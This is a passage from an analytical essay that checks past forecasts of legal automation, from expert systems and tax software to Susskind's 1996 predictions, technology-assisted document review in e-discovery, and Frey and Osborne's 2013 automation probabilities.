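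Leith objects to more than vague wording. He regards law as a contest in which each side argues for its own reading, and he finds the idea of two lawyers waving rival printouts at a judge ludicrous. This is a good argument against a program that argues cases, but a weaker one against a program that works out entitlements, since most people's citizenship never comes before a judge. He also complains that the "if" of formal logic is a poor match for the "if" of English. Philosophers debate this, but the complaint does not show that the program got Peter's citizenship wrong.

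Capper and Susskind answered their critics in an appendix to their book. Marek Sergot's 2002 portrait of Robert Kowalski, who led the Imperial College group, rejected nearly all of Leith's criticisms, by Leith's account. The legal scholar Graham Greenleaf argued in 1989 that once people gave up the notion of robot lawyers, building legal expert systems was "feasible, useful and still just as challenging". Kowalski had claimed in 1980 that first-order logic was the only suitable language for representing information. In 2001 he admitted that logic programming in general had "failed to live up to some of our most ambitious promises", and he pointed in particular to its failure to replace ordinary programming languages.

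Leith thinks money kept the optimism going. The Alvey Programme, a government effort to rescue Britain's computing industry, spent £200 million of public funds across many fields, and industry added nearly as much. In his view, researchers promised whatever would attract grants, and work on more useful tools such as legal search engines dried up. His account is partisan, and he concedes that the tone of his 1986 attack on the Imperial College group was perhaps too strong. But he and Susskind agree on whether lawyers took up the programs, the question that matters most for checking forecasts.

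Leith also underestimated machines. In 2010 he listed natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, among the Alvey fields that had never become central to computing. That field has since produced the chatbots that now draft legal briefs.

### Tax software

Millions of people did come to use programs that question them, apply statutory rules and reach a legal conclusion. Consumer tax programs such as TurboTax, sold in the United States since the 1980s, ask about the user's income, family and deductions, calculate the tax and fill in the return. Sergot and colleagues came closest to expecting something like this when they suggested that companies could build payroll systems directly on tax and sick-pay law, and that airlines could build systems on their refund rules.

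A tax program hardly counts as an expert system by Leith's standard. He calls yes-or-no questionnaires a distant relative of the expert system and points out that they are much older. The label matters little when checking forecasts of automation, because the software does a legal task and ordinary people pay for it.

Tax-return software avoids most of the problems that caused the Latent Damage System to fail. Nearly every adult with an income has to deal with a return every year, so a publisher can spread the cost of updating the rules over a huge number of buyers. Most of the answers users enter are amounts and dates. Buyers also save their own time or a preparer's fee.

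Human tax preparers still complete roughly half of individual federal returns in the United States, after some forty years of competition from software. One reason is that many users of the software would otherwise have struggled through the forms alone. D'Amato had made a similar point about DOCTOR, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, arguing that most people couldn't afford a human therapist and so had to choose between a computer and nothing. The steady share of returns is only indirect evidence about the number of preparers. That number could have grown more slowly than the number of returns, because preparers use software too and each may now handle more returns.

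### The forecasts marked

| Forecast | Can a machine do it? | Wide use? | Fewer jobs? | By what date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan and Headrick, 1970: a range of possible outcomes | Too vague | Too vague | Too vague | None given |
| D'Amato, 1977: computers will decide few cases on the merits | No forecast | Right so far | Too vague | None given |
| Sergot and colleagues, 1986: programs can apply written rules to individual cases | Right, where the words need no interpretation | No forecast | No forecast | None given |
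| Susskind, mid-1980s: widespread use is just around the corner | Right in narrow fields | Wrong | No forecast | Wrong |
| Butterworths, 1988: expert systems will be vital to legal practice | Right in narrow fields | Wrong for the 1990s | No forecast | None given |

Butterworths gets a "wrong" for the 1990s only because a publisher selling floppy disks in 1988 presumably did not mean the 2020s.

The column on jobs is nearly empty because nobody in this group estimated how many jobs would be lost. The growth in American paralegal jobs after 1984 is weak evidence about expert systems, since so few law offices ever used one.

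## Richard Susskind's 1996 forecast of a twenty-year transformation

By the end of the 1980s Susskind had left expert systems for simpler law-office software, and the World Wide Web then gave him a new way to reach the public. Lawyers could write plain guidance once and put it online for thousands of people, instead of encoding statutes as rules. He built *The Future of Law* (1996) around that idea, and the book is probably the most influential forecast about the legal profession with a date attached.

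### What Susskind forecast

The book covers a great deal, but four of its claims are definite enough to check:

1. Lawyers and clients will communicate mainly by email.
2. Legal information will be available online, and lawyers will start their research there.
3. Legal service will shift from one-to-one advice to packaged information.
4. The shift will take about twenty years.

The third claim matters most. Susskind expected the client to become a "user" and the lawyer a "legal information engineer". The lawyer would write guidance for many users at once, at a price that hardly depended on the hours spent. He also expected a large "latent legal market" to emerge among people who need legal help but lack the money or the courage to hire a lawyer. Unlike the British consultants who later estimated job losses in law, he did not put a number on jobs.

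He hedged the date heavily. He called the book a "tentative hypothesis" and wrote that it would be "silly to guess" exactly when the change would come, but his general feeling was "over the next 20 years or so". Robin Widdison of Durham University took the book to cover a generation of thirty years or more. Nobody could judge its accuracy with confidence for at least a decade, Widdison (1996) wrote in *Future Perfect?*, a review that otherwise praised it. Twenty years is still the fair test, because Susskind himself later gave the period as 1996 to 2016, "give or take", in *Legal informatics* (2010), an extract from his 2008 book *The End of Lawyers?*

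### Email and online legal information

Susskind recalls in Practice Source's *OUP To Republish 30 Yr Ed of Susskind's, THE FUTURE OF LAW* that only one person in 25 in the UK was online in 1996 and most lawyers had never seen the web. He told Legal Talk Network's *How Technology Will Change Justice* (2020) that his forecast about email led the Law Society of England and Wales, the solicitors' professional body, to object to his speaking in public at all. The Law Society story rests on his word, but he was clearly ahead of most lawyers.

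Email became routine well before 2016. Casey Flaherty, a lawyer and consultant, recalls that within a decade of the forecast, a lawyer told a court he did not check his email regularly, and the court did not accept the excuse. This is an anecdote rather than survey data, but even Susskind's critics do not dispute the point.

Online legal information also arrived early. In *Towards ‘Open Lawyering’* (2011), an article for the Society for Computers and Law, the IT contracts lawyer Jeremy Newton checked all twelve of the shifts that Susskind had predicted. He found that the British government already offered the vast majority of current statutes free online, and marked the forecast about online legal information as plainly correct. But Susskind had also expected the information to be easy to digest, and Newton found many official sites hard to search. Chatbots have since made it much easier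 to ask about the law in plain English, though their answers are sometimes wrong.

*Back to the Future* (Nelson and Simek, 2013), an American assessment, is more favorable. It credits Susskind with foreseeing email, video conferences, online training and the sale of standard legal documents by companies such as LegalZoom. The clearest error it identifies is his forecast that televisions and computers would merge in British homes within three to five years. Nelson and Simek run a legal technology firm and wrote as admirers. Most of the successes they list concern technology in general, and they did not check whether lawyers still mainly advised one client at a time.

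### Packaged information and paid advice

Newton's answer to that question was mostly no. Reusable guidance had become plentiful, but most firms still charged by the hour, and his business clients seldom wanted to use the free material themselves. Susskind had forecast that traditional practice would shrink to a "relatively small fraction" of the profession, and it had not. Newton admitted that his clients were a biased sample, since they had all chosen to hire a lawyer, and that people writing a will or making a consumer complaint might behave differently.

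Newton then forecast that traditional practice would probably not be a small fraction in another fifteen years either. That period ended in February 2026, and he was right. But he was wrong to write that no legal information service could simplify difficult legal concepts or explain them in plain English, since chatbots now do both.

The best test of the third claim would be the share of legal spending that still goes to lawyers for advice, but the evidence on this is indirect. Clients spent around $65 billion on the top 100 US law firms in 2007, according to Susskind, who conceded that "the substantive work of lawyers has yet to be reconfigured". He also said, in Legal Futures' *Susskind*, that the other kinds of fee firms offered were generally variations on hourly billing. Rose (2026) reports in *Susskind: Judgement will not save lawyers from march of AI* that he was still describing elite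 firms that privately saw AI as a way to raise profits within their old pyramid of a few partners and many juniors.

In 2007, a critic on the legal technology blog Prism Legal asked for data to support Susskind's claims and named a fall in the number of lawyers per capita as "the ultimate indicator". He had just joined a legal outsourcing company, so he had little reason to defend traditional practice. By the Bureau of Labor Statistics' counts, the United States had about 2.4 lawyers per thousand residents in both 1995 and 2010, and about 2.5 in 2024. Susskind wrote mainly about Britain, but he said that his arguments applied directly to all Anglo-American legal systems.

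Susskind's forecast looks better when measured by legal questions answered rather than by money. By 2006 the British government alone ran some 2,500 websites, many of which gave practical legal guidance. Free websites had probably answered more legal questions than lawyers long before 2016, and chatbots must have widened the gap. Much of this is the latent market he described, which could grow even if nobody stopped paying a lawyer. His third claim was therefore roughly right about where the public gets legal help, but wrong about what lawyers do and how they charge for it.

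### Online courts

Nelson and Simek also credit the book with foreseeing hearings by video. Susskind later went much further and argued that court is a service rather than a place. He helped write a 2015 proposal for online dispute resolution in England and Wales, and by the end of 2016 the idea had support among judges and government funding, according to SCL's *Has the Future Arrived?* (2016). He urged the courts to run pilots first.

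Susskind imagines two generations of online court. In the first, human judges decide cases from documents that the parties send in, and the court's website helps people understand their rights and settle. In the second, software makes some of the decisions. In 2020 he was still arguing for the first generation, for use in low-value disputes. People in England and Wales can now bring and defend small money claims online, but human judges still decide the contested ones. This forecast had barely begun to come true by 2016 and has partly come true since.

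### How the dates moved

Halfway through the twenty years, Susskind still held to his timetable. In a lecture printed as SCL's *The Next Ten Years* (2006), he predicted that auctions for standardized legal work would be prevalent within ten years and that law firms that resisted change would be committing "commercial suicide". Auctions never became a usual way to hire lawyers, and large firms that kept billing by the hour did very well. In 2008, in *The end of lawyers?*, Rappaport asked him about his misses. Susskind conceded that online auctions and deal rooms had not really arrived but said "their day will come yet".

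By 2013 Susskind thought his original forecast was two or three years out and would come true before the end of the decade (Nicholson, 2013, *Moving up the gears*). In the same interview he said people would one day describe a legal problem to a computer and get an answer. He would not promise this within the next decade, but thought it would probably happen during the careers of students then graduating. Nine years later ChatGPT was doing this, though with many mistakes.

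At the lecture for the book's twentieth anniversary in 2016, Susskind declined to grade his own forecast, but he reviewed its main themes and said that countless online initiatives had confirmed the general direction. In the 2020 interview he said that he had the direction right but was "probably five years out", and that he expected most of the predictions to come true in a couple of years.

Meanwhile, Susskind made new forecasts with new dates. *Tomorrow's Lawyers* (2013) opens with the claim, reprinted in *Living Through a Paradigm Shift*, that legal institutions will change more in two decades than in the previous two centuries. In *The Future of the Professions* (2015), he and his son Daniel predicted that the gradual dismantling of the traditional professions was perhaps two to three decades away, according to practicePRO (2016). In 2016 he said the traditional role of the lawyer had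 about fifteen years left, as Garber (2016) reports in *Traditional lawyer model under threat*.

| Year of forecast | What Susskind expected | Due date |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Legal service becomes largely an information service | About 2016 |
| 2013 | The 1996 shift comes, slightly late | Before 2020 |
| 2013 | More change than in the previous two centuries | About 2033 |
| 2015 | Technology gradually dismantles the traditional professions | About 2035 to 2045 |
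| 2016 | The traditional lawyer's role changes radically or disappears | About 2031 |
| 2020 | Most of the 1996 predictions have come true | About 2022 |
| 2026 | Generative AI is reliable for most practical purposes | Early 2030s |

The third edition of *Tomorrow's Lawyers* still predicted radical change. The legal scholar Rónán Kennedy, in SCL's *BOOK REVIEW* (2023), found its forecasts better grounded than most commentary on chatbots, but objected that Susskind seemed to assume AI could only improve. Susskind is more worried about AI's risks in *How to Think About AI* (2025), and Botsford's *Book review* of it includes no forecast date for lawyers.

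The thirtieth-anniversary edition (2026) reprints the 1996 text unaltered, with a new commentary on each chapter. Beck-aktuell's German review, *Rezension "The Future of Law"* (2026), describes the commentary as quite self-critical. The review concludes that not every prediction fully came true but that the core ones anticipated what happened. Susskind now calls his general thesis, that technology would transform legal practice, "rather self-evident and prosaic".

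### "Right direction, wrong date"

Flaherty defends Susskind's record more strongly than Susskind does, writing that outlandish predictions keep turning into common sense and asking, "Isn't that what being right looks like?"

Some of Susskind's claims could have proved wrong. His email forecast could have failed because lawyers might have kept to letters and phone calls for the sake of confidentiality, as many of them expected to. His general thesis, that technology would change legal practice, was much safer. Only a lasting retreat from computers could have counted against it, which was unlikely by 1996, while almost any new product that lawyers bought could count as support.

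Susskind's claim about packaged information was a testable forecast, and it proved wrong. In 2016, when it was due to come true, clients were still paying lawyers mainly for advice on their own affairs, mostly at prices based on time. Susskind moved the date to the end of the decade and then to about 2022, but the claim failed both times for the same reason.

Between 1996 and 2020, the date by which Susskind expected the transformation moved back by only about six years, so the change seemed to be getting closer. But in the new edition he says that AI will let people who are not lawyers handle their own legal affairs "in the long run", as Rose puts it. That is very close to what he forecast for 2016, and it is still in the future thirty years after he made the forecast. In the short term, he says, AI in law simply means improving traditional practice within the existing business model.

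The defense is much stronger for the software. In 1996 Susskind described a "technology lag" in which computers had become very good at storing and sending information but were still poor at sifting and analyzing it. In 2006 he expected the lag to close in about ten years. Chatbots that can search, summarize and apply legal texts reached the public at the end of 2022, roughly six years later than he expected, which is a respectable result for such a forecast.

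Susskind mistakenly expected the market to adopt legal software as it developed. In 2007, Prism Legal listed several reasons to doubt this. American ethics rules made it hard for anyone but lawyers to serve consumers, many clients wanted a person to guide them, and nobody had found a way to make interactive legal advice profitable beyond a few niches. Better software weakens the last reason but has much less effect on the other two.

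Susskind often says that he only lays out a buffet of possibilities, and he told Nicholson that whether the changes came slowly or quickly would be up to many of his readers. That is reasonable for an adviser to say, but it makes his dates nearly impossible to refute, because he can always blame a delay on lawyers who would not change.

Susskind's newest forecast is easier to check. He expects that by the early 2030s generative AI will be reliable for most practical purposes, most systems will no longer need human supervision, and human checkers will be more likely to make the results worse than better. He will have been wrong if lawyers who check AI's work in 2033 still remove more errors than they add.

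## Document review software and the 2011 forecast that one lawyer would do the work of 500

Susskind's forecast covered the whole legal profession, while the best-known forecast of 2011 concerned only document review. Mike Lynch, the founder of the British software company Autonomy, told the New York Times that one lawyer would be enough for work that had once required 500.

The task was document review. In an American lawsuit, each side must hand over the relevant documents it holds. Lawyers call this stage discovery, or e-discovery when the documents are electronic. Before handing anything over, a company's lawyers go through its files to find what the other side has asked for and to withhold privileged documents, mainly confidential exchanges between the company and its lawyers. In a big case, this used to take dozens of junior lawyers months of reading.

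### The figures in the article

*Lawyers Face Displacement By Computers At Fraction Of Cost* (Recht, 2011) excerpts "Armies of Expensive Lawyers, Replaced by Cheaper Software", an article by Times reporter John Markoff. The excerpt begins with a 1978 Justice Department antitrust suit against CBS. Five television studios caught up in the suit examined six million documents for more than $2.2 million, much of which went to lawyers and paralegals. In January 2011, Blackstone Discovery, a California company, helped analyze 1.5 million documents for less than $100,000.

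These figures support a much smaller claim than Lynch's. The studios paid about 37 cents a document, or $1.23 in 2011 dollars, and Blackstone's client paid under 7 cents. That makes the software roughly 18 times cheaper, though the true gap is probably smaller because the client presumably also paid lawyers to read what the software found.

Lynch, whose company sold e-discovery software, expected the newest software to halve the remaining staff again, and he thought the American legal sector would probably employ fewer people. Herbert Roitblat, who worked for another vendor, was more careful. He told Markoff that someone still had to read the documents the software picked out, according to *Cheaper Software*, a repost of the end of the article.

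Lynch gave no date for his forecast. He also compared manual review with "e-discovery", a term that covers everything from keyword searches to software that learns. One lawyer using keyword searches could get through a pile of documents that once took 500 people to read, if it didn't matter how many relevant documents the searches missed.

### How technology-assisted review works

Technology-assisted review, also called predictive coding, learns from lawyers' decisions much as a spam filter learns from its users. Peck (2012), in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, set out one version in detail. Andrew Peck was a federal magistrate judge in New York, and the case involved about three million emails. Slightly simplified, the plan had five steps:

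1. Senior lawyers read a random sample of 2,399 emails and label each one relevant or not. They add other emails that they choose themselves or find with keywords.
2. The software looks for features that the relevant emails share, then scores every email in the collection from 0 to 100.
3. The lawyers read at least 500 more emails to see whether the software is still finding new relevant ones, and it learns from their corrections. They do this seven times.
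4. The lawyers choose a cutoff score, read the emails above it and hand over the relevant ones.
5. They read a random sample of 2,399 rejected emails to estimate what the software missed.

Most of the saving comes from ranking the documents. A vendor told the ABA Journal for *A New View of Review* that, in one matter, 77% of the relevant documents were in 4% of the collection.

Lawyers judge a review by its recall and precision. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the review found. Precision is the share of the documents it picked out that are relevant.

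Suppose a company has 100,000 emails, of which 2,000 are relevant. The software picks out 2,500, and 1,600 of those are relevant. Recall is 1,600 ÷ 2,000, or 80%, and precision is 1,600 ÷ 2,500, or 64%.

In a real case nobody knows that there are 2,000 relevant emails, so the lawyers have to estimate the number. They read a random 2,400 of the 97,500 rejected emails and find 10 relevant ones. That suggests about 406 missed emails in the whole pile and a recall of 80%. But another sample could easily contain 6 or 15 relevant emails, and the estimate of recall would then be 87% or 72%.

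The odd figure of 2,399 comes from a standard formula for estimating a share from a random sample:

*sample size = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ margin of error²*

With a margin of two percentage points, this gives a sample of 2,401 emails, which a small correction for the size of the collection reduces to 2,399. The margin applies to the share of emails that are relevant, not to recall, which is much harder to estimate precisely when only one or two emails in a hundred are relevant. Opposing lawyers therefore still had plenty to argue about after agreeing on the sample.

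### Keyword search and human readers

The standard evidence against keyword search predates most document review software. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested an IBM search program on just under 40,000 documents from a real corporate lawsuit. Two defense lawyers made 51 requests for information, which two experienced paralegals turned into searches. The paralegals revised each search until the lawyer who had made the request stated in writing that it had found at least 75% of the relevant documents.

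Blair and Maron then estimated what the searches had missed by having the lawyers judge samples from parts of the collection likely to contain more useful documents. Precision averaged 79%, but recall averaged only 20%, and even that was an upper estimate. The lawyers had greatly overestimated how much they had found because they saw only the documents the searches returned, most of which were useful. When a lawyer ran five of the searches himself, average recall was 15%, against 11% for the paralegals, a difference that could easily be chance. Blair and Maron blamed the search method, because a searcher has to guess the exact words that other people used.

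Reading everything is not reliable either. Peck and many others relied on a 2011 comparison by Maura Grossman, a litigator, and Gordon Cormack, a computer scientist. Grossman and Cormack used the results of a 2009 contest in which teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from the failed energy company Enron for evidence in an invented lawsuit. Law students and professional reviewers had also read samples of the same emails, and a senior lawyer had ruled on disputed ones.

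Across five requests, the software-assisted teams averaged 77% recall and 85% precision, while the human readers averaged 59% and 32%. The difference in precision was far too large to be due to chance, but the difference in recall could have been. On average, people in the software-assisted teams read 1.9% of the collection. Many of the human mistakes were plain oversights. For example, a professional reviewer looking for documents about gambling on football rejected an email telling a colleague that he owed $80 for fantasy football.

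Grossman and Cormack compared ordinary readers with unusually good software. They chose the two of the contest's eleven teams that seemed most likely to beat human review, and Cormack had run one of them. The other team depended on many narrow, carefully written search queries, and writing those is closer to expert work than to machine learning. Recall in the contest's later results ranged from 38% to 85%, according to ABA Journal's *Still Searching*. Jason Baron, a founder of the contest, told the magazine that he wanted to "put the brakes on the hype".

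Still, the forecast that software could do this task was right. By 2011, good software used by skilled people could sort documents for relevance at least as well as teams of human readers. It could do so without understanding the law, and people were worse at the task than they thought.

### What the software saved

*Where the Money Goes* (2012), by the American research institute RAND, is the best evidence on costs from the time. RAND collected data on 57 cases from eight very large companies and interviewed their legal staff. Review typically made up 73% of the cost of producing electronic documents, processing the files 19%, and collecting them 8%. About 70% of the money went to outside law firms.

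None of the eight companies was using predictive coding for review. The companies volunteered and were not a representative sample, but they had some of the strongest reasons to adopt it.

The fastest reading speeds claimed were around 100 documents an hour, or 36 seconds each, and RAND thought there was little room to go faster. It set a target of cutting review costs by three-quarters, which it thought predictive coding could meet, while Lynch's ratio of 500 to one implies a cut of 99.8%.

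Other evidence from these years can be put on the same scale by asking how many of Lynch's 500 lawyers would still have work.

| Evidence | What it measured | Lawyers left out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Lynch's forecast | Staff | 1 |
| Grossman and Cormack's experiment | Documents that people read | About 10 |
| A litigator's estimate that 10 experts can do more than 100 contract reviewers | Staff | Fewer than 50 |
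| A 2009 study by the vendor Equivio | Lawyers' review hours | About 100 |
| One case at the law firm WilmerHale | Total cost of review | About 240 |

The rows measure different things, so the comparison is rough. WilmerHale's 52% saving, for instance, is net of the software's price, so the saving in lawyers' hours was presumably larger. But the only figures from working law firms fall far short of one lawyer doing the work of 500, and even in the experiment, which probably shows the software at its best, the gain was only a tenth of the forecast.

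### The Da Silva Moore case

RAND's interviewees were waiting because no judge had approved the software and few lawyers wanted to be the first to defend it in court. RAND suspected that law firms also did not want to lose the income. Peck's opinion of February 2012, which came out shortly before RAND's report, removed the legal obstacle. The case was a sex discrimination suit by five women against the advertising group Publicis and its public relations subsidiary, MSL. Peck wrote that his opinion appeared to be the first in which a court had approved computer-assisted review.

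Both sides had accepted the software in principle but disagreed about how to use it. MSL wanted to review and hand over only the 40,000 highest-scoring emails, which it expected to cost $200,000, or $5 each. Peck called this a "pig in a poke", because nobody could know where to stop until the software had been trained. The women's lawyers also wanted to set in advance how many relevant emails could turn up among the rejects. Peck thought that was premature, and that one damaging email there would matter more than several repetitive ones. To reassure the other side, MSL agreed to hand over all the non-privileged emails it had used to train the software, including the irrelevant ones.

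Peck insisted that this was "not a case of machine replacing humans", and the workload partly supports him. At RAND's top speed, reading three million emails would take 30,000 hours, or about fifteen lawyers working for a year. Lynch's ratio of 500 to one would cut that to 60 hours, enough to read 6,000 emails. The plan in this case required lawyers to read more than 12,000 before they began reviewing emails to hand over. Adding the 40,000 that MSL proposed brings the total to about 520 hours. Reading every email would still take nearly sixty times as long, which is close to the saving Grossman and Cormack measured.

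Peck wrote that reading everything, which would have taken 30,000 hours, was too expensive in a case of this size. The realistic alternative was to narrow down the documents with keywords and read what remained, even though a search for "training" alone returned 165,208 emails. Much of the labor the software saved was therefore work that no client would have paid for.

### Adoption and the contract reviewers

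Other judges followed the same year. Crowell & Moring's *E-Discovery* (2013), the law firm's announcement of a news conference, called 2012 a landmark because both federal and state judges had approved such software in published opinions. It also described armies of young lawyers and contract attorneys as "now so necessary" for large cases, two years after the Times had reported that software was replacing them.

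The evidence on how many lawyers used the software is patchy, and much of it comes from enthusiasts. *The Electronic Eye* (Li, 2011) found several of the largest American firms using it. The head of Morgan Lewis's e-discovery practice estimated that three-quarters of such work went through predictive coding. The head of Reed Smith's had not adopted it and still thought human review gave the best quality. At about the same time, RAND found that none of the companies it studied used predictive coding. Firms proud of their software were probably more willing to talk to a reporter, and a firm could count a case as using it even if people then read most of the documents.

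The people most at risk were contract reviewers, whose prospects were already poor. Chapin (2011) noted in *Contract Coders* that the Wall Street Journal had portrayed the job as a last resort for discouraged lawyers, and that the New York Times had also reported how badly reviewers were faring. RAND thought that their pay in the United States might already have hit bottom. A vendor's marketing chief told the ABA Journal that only reviewers overseas would lose their jobs, though the vendor had a commercial reason to tell American law firms this.

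Five years later, Law360's *Mindless Lawyering* (2016) placed contract reviewers "on the precipice of extinction" and predicted that software might "soon" do their work. Like Susskind's forecast, this renewed one gave no date. By then, large firms' own lawyers spent only 4% of their time on document review, because the firms had already outsourced or automated the basic work, according to research summarized in Hot Air's *Sorry, a robot is not about to replace your lawyer* (2017). Official statistics do not count contract reviewers separately, so nobody can say how many lost work to software, how many lost it to workers in other countries, and how many found better jobs.

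### The skeptics of 2011

Sharon Nelson, the legal technologist who later co-wrote a favorable assessment of Susskind, accepted the Times's forecast within days. In *Armies of Document Review Lawyers to be Replaced by Software* (2011), she predicted that software would replace these lawyers sooner than people imagined, because clients would force their law firms to save the money. Others doubted the forecast, and their reasons mostly held up.

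Dorf argued in *Robots Versus Aliens* that software would mostly take work that Americans were about to lose anyway. Clients had become careful about costs, and law firms had already sent much of their document review to English-speaking lawyers and paralegals in cheaper countries. He thought there had never been a good reason to pay hundreds of dollars an hour for junior associates to do it.

Dorf was right that software alone did not explain the decline, and the later figure of 4% fits his account. He probably overstated how much work had gone abroad. Outside law firms still received most of the money in RAND's cases, and RAND thought that concerns about security, supervision and privilege would keep foreign reviewers out of most lawsuits. Dorf agreed with Lynch that American lawyers would work fewer hours in total, but he did not think the profession should regret the loss.

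The linguist Mark Liberman, in Language Log's *Legal automation* (2011), blamed the shortage of legal jobs first on the recession and then on law schools that had recruited too many students. A later Bureau of Labor Statistics article supports him on the recession, describing how businesses that could not get credit after 2008 bought less legal work and how the industry responded by cutting staff. Liberman allowed that better software could make the market for young lawyers worse over the next ten years. He found the opposite possibility more frightening, that cheaper legal work would lead to many more lawsuits.

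eDiscovery Daily's *Despite What NY Times Says, Lawyers Not Going Away* made the most practical objection. Someone has to sample the results, decide whether they are good enough and run the search again, and that someone is usually a lawyer. Its writer, who had worked in litigation support for over twenty years, expected the armies to need fewer foot soldiers but still plenty of officers. This describes the plan in Da Silva Moore quite well, down to the senior lawyers who labeled the first emails.

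The warning nevertheless spread much further than the objections. Remus and Levy, a law professor and an economist, wrote that it had become "common wisdom". According to eDiscovery Daily's *The Age of eDiscovery Automation May Be Upon Us*, Markoff returned to the subject in January 2016 and reported that automation might affect lawyers less than many of them feared, in an article called "The End of Lawyers? Not So Fast."

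### Why there was still so much work

The economist James Bessen used e-discovery as his main example of automation that did not destroy jobs. In an article for The Atlantic, he accepted that computers did the work better and more cheaply, citing a study in which software found 95% of the relevant documents and people found only 51%. But he argued that paralegal employment had grown after the software spread. Government counts support his claim about paralegals, whose number rose by nearly half between 2010 and 2024.

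This is good evidence against the idea that e-discovery would eliminate most jobs in law offices, but weaker evidence about document review, because paralegals do many other things and their number might have grown more without the software. Bessen also covered more than a decade of e-discovery software, most of which was keyword search and file handling, since predictive coding had hardly reached large companies by 2011. Lynch's broader forecast has proved less accurate, as the American legal services industry employs more people in 2026 than it did just after the financial crisis.

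One reason is that lawsuits came to involve more documents. In 1978, a federal antitrust suit against a television network produced six million documents. By 2012, a discrimination suit by just five employees involved three million. The head of e-discovery at Morgan Lewis told Li that data volumes had risen exponentially every year since 2004. A manager at WilmerHale pointed out that reading only 10% of a million documents still means reading 100,000.

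Negotiating how to search for documents also took up some of the labor saved on reading them. When software learns from examples, the other side can dispute who labeled the sample, which examples they used and how many rounds of training were enough. Lawyers and vendors' experts argued over these points at several hearings in Da Silva Moore.

Cheaper review probably also led to more review. American courts limit discovery when its burden or cost outweighs its likely benefit. If the cost per document falls, a request that was once excessive may become reasonable, and opposing lawyers have an incentive to make it. When Peck rejected MSL's limit of 40,000 emails, he said that the right number depended on the results as well as the cost. Because the opponent partly determines how much is reviewed, the company paying for the review cannot count on keeping all the savings. How much extra review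 resulted across all lawsuits is unknown.

### Review with language models

Since 2023, vendors have been building review tools on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. A lawyer describes in ordinary English what counts as relevant, and the model classifies each document as relevant or not, usually with an explanation. The lawyer no longer needs thousands of labeled examples to begin. The software can also summarize documents and suggest which ones are privileged, two jobs that earlier programs did poorly or not at all.

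These tools make Lynch's ratio much more plausible than it was in 2011. In a case the size of Da Silva Moore, one lawyer doing the work of 500 would have time to read about 6,000 emails. That would cover one sample of 2,399 to test the instructions and another to check the documents the tools rejected, but little else. The ratio therefore works only if nobody reads most of the documents before they go to the other side.

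Companies have good reason to be careful about that, because handing over a privileged email by mistake can damage their case. Federal rules also require a lawyer to sign each response to a discovery request, certifying that it follows a reasonable inquiry. The rules do not require a person to read every document, and Peck pointed out that no lawyer could honestly certify a complete search of three million emails by any method. Clients, judges and opponents have accepted many errors from human reviewers, often without knowing it, and how much reading people still do will depend mostly on how many errors they will accept from software.

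## Frey and Osborne's 2013 probabilities and the British forecasts built on them

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne cited the New York Times article about document review to show that software was already taking over tasks from paralegals and from contract and patent lawyers. They then estimated the probability that computers could do each of 702 American occupations. They put paralegals at 94%, legal secretaries at 98% and lawyers at 3.5%, and concluded that 47% of all US jobs were at high risk of automation. Consultants in Britain and other countries soon applied the same probabilities to their national workforces.

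### How they reached the numbers

Frey and Osborne began by judging 70 occupations with a group of machine learning researchers, choosing the ones they felt surest about. They read each occupation's description and task list in O*NET, the Labor Department's database, and asked whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do the tasks, given enough data. An occupation got a 1 only if they thought computers could do every task, perhaps after some simplification, and a 0 otherwise. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, counted 37 ones among the 70.

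Next, Frey and Osborne used nine O*NET ratings to represent three things they thought would stay hard for computers over the next decade or two. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped working positions represented handling objects. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts represented creativity. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others represented social intelligence.

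They then trained a statistical classifier to link the ratings to the labels. It gives each occupation a score, *f*, on the assumption that occupations with similar ratings should have similar scores, and converts the score into a probability:

*probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−f)*

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, which is the default for an occupation that resembles none of the labeled ones. A score of 2.75 gives 94%, and a score of −3.3 gives about 3.5%.

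Frey and Osborne tested the classifier a hundred times, each time training it on half of the labeled occupations and comparing its results for the other half with the labels. Given one occupation labeled automatable and one labeled not, it gave the first a higher probability about 89% of the time. So the labels were consistent enough for nine ratings to reproduce most of them. But a test against the researchers' own labels can't show whether those labels were right.

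Last, they ran the classifier on all 702 occupations and called any result above 70% high risk. These are the results for law:

| Occupation | Researchers' label | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | Not automatable | 3.5% |
| Arbitrators and mediators | – | 6% |
| Judges and magistrates | Not automatable | 40% |
| Judicial law clerks | Automatable | 41% |
| Court reporters | – | 50% |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | – | 64% |
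| Paralegals and legal assistants | Automatable | 94% |
| Legal secretaries | – | 98% |
| Title examiners, who check property records | – | 99% |

The two most quoted legal figures, for paralegals and lawyers, are close to the researchers' own labels, which marked paralegals as automatable and lawyers as not. Other results differed from the labels. The researchers gave waiters a 0, meaning not automatable, but the classifier gave them a 94% probability of automation. Judges and their law clerks got opposite labels but almost the same probability, presumably because the two jobs have similar scores on the nine ratings. The researchers didn't label legal secretaries, so the 98% for that job comes entirely from the ratings.

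### What a probability of 94% means

The 94% is the classifier's estimated probability that "fully automatable" is the right label for paralegals. It concerns technical potential, and does not mean that software can do 94% of a paralegal's tasks, that 94% of paralegals will lose their jobs, or that any one paralegal has a 94% chance of being out of work by a given date.

Testing whether such a probability was accurate takes a group of occupations. Twenty-one occupations share the paralegals' 94%, among them accountants, waiters, bicycle repairers and cement masons. If the probabilities are accurate, about twenty of the 21 should prove fully automatable. In late 2026 employers were still hiring people in all of them. That counts against Frey and Osborne's probabilities but doesn't refute them, because a machine may be able to do a job that employers still give to people. Frey and Osborne wrote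 that one can judge whether an occupation is computerizable only once someone has computerized it, at "some indeterminate point in the future". Because this sets no deadline, the 94% could still be right even if paralegals were still working in fifty years.

The forecast is almost as vague about timing. Frey and Osborne expected high-risk jobs to become automatable "relatively soon, perhaps over the next decade or two", and elsewhere wrote of an unspecified number of years. On the most generous reading, the forecast period ends in about 2033.

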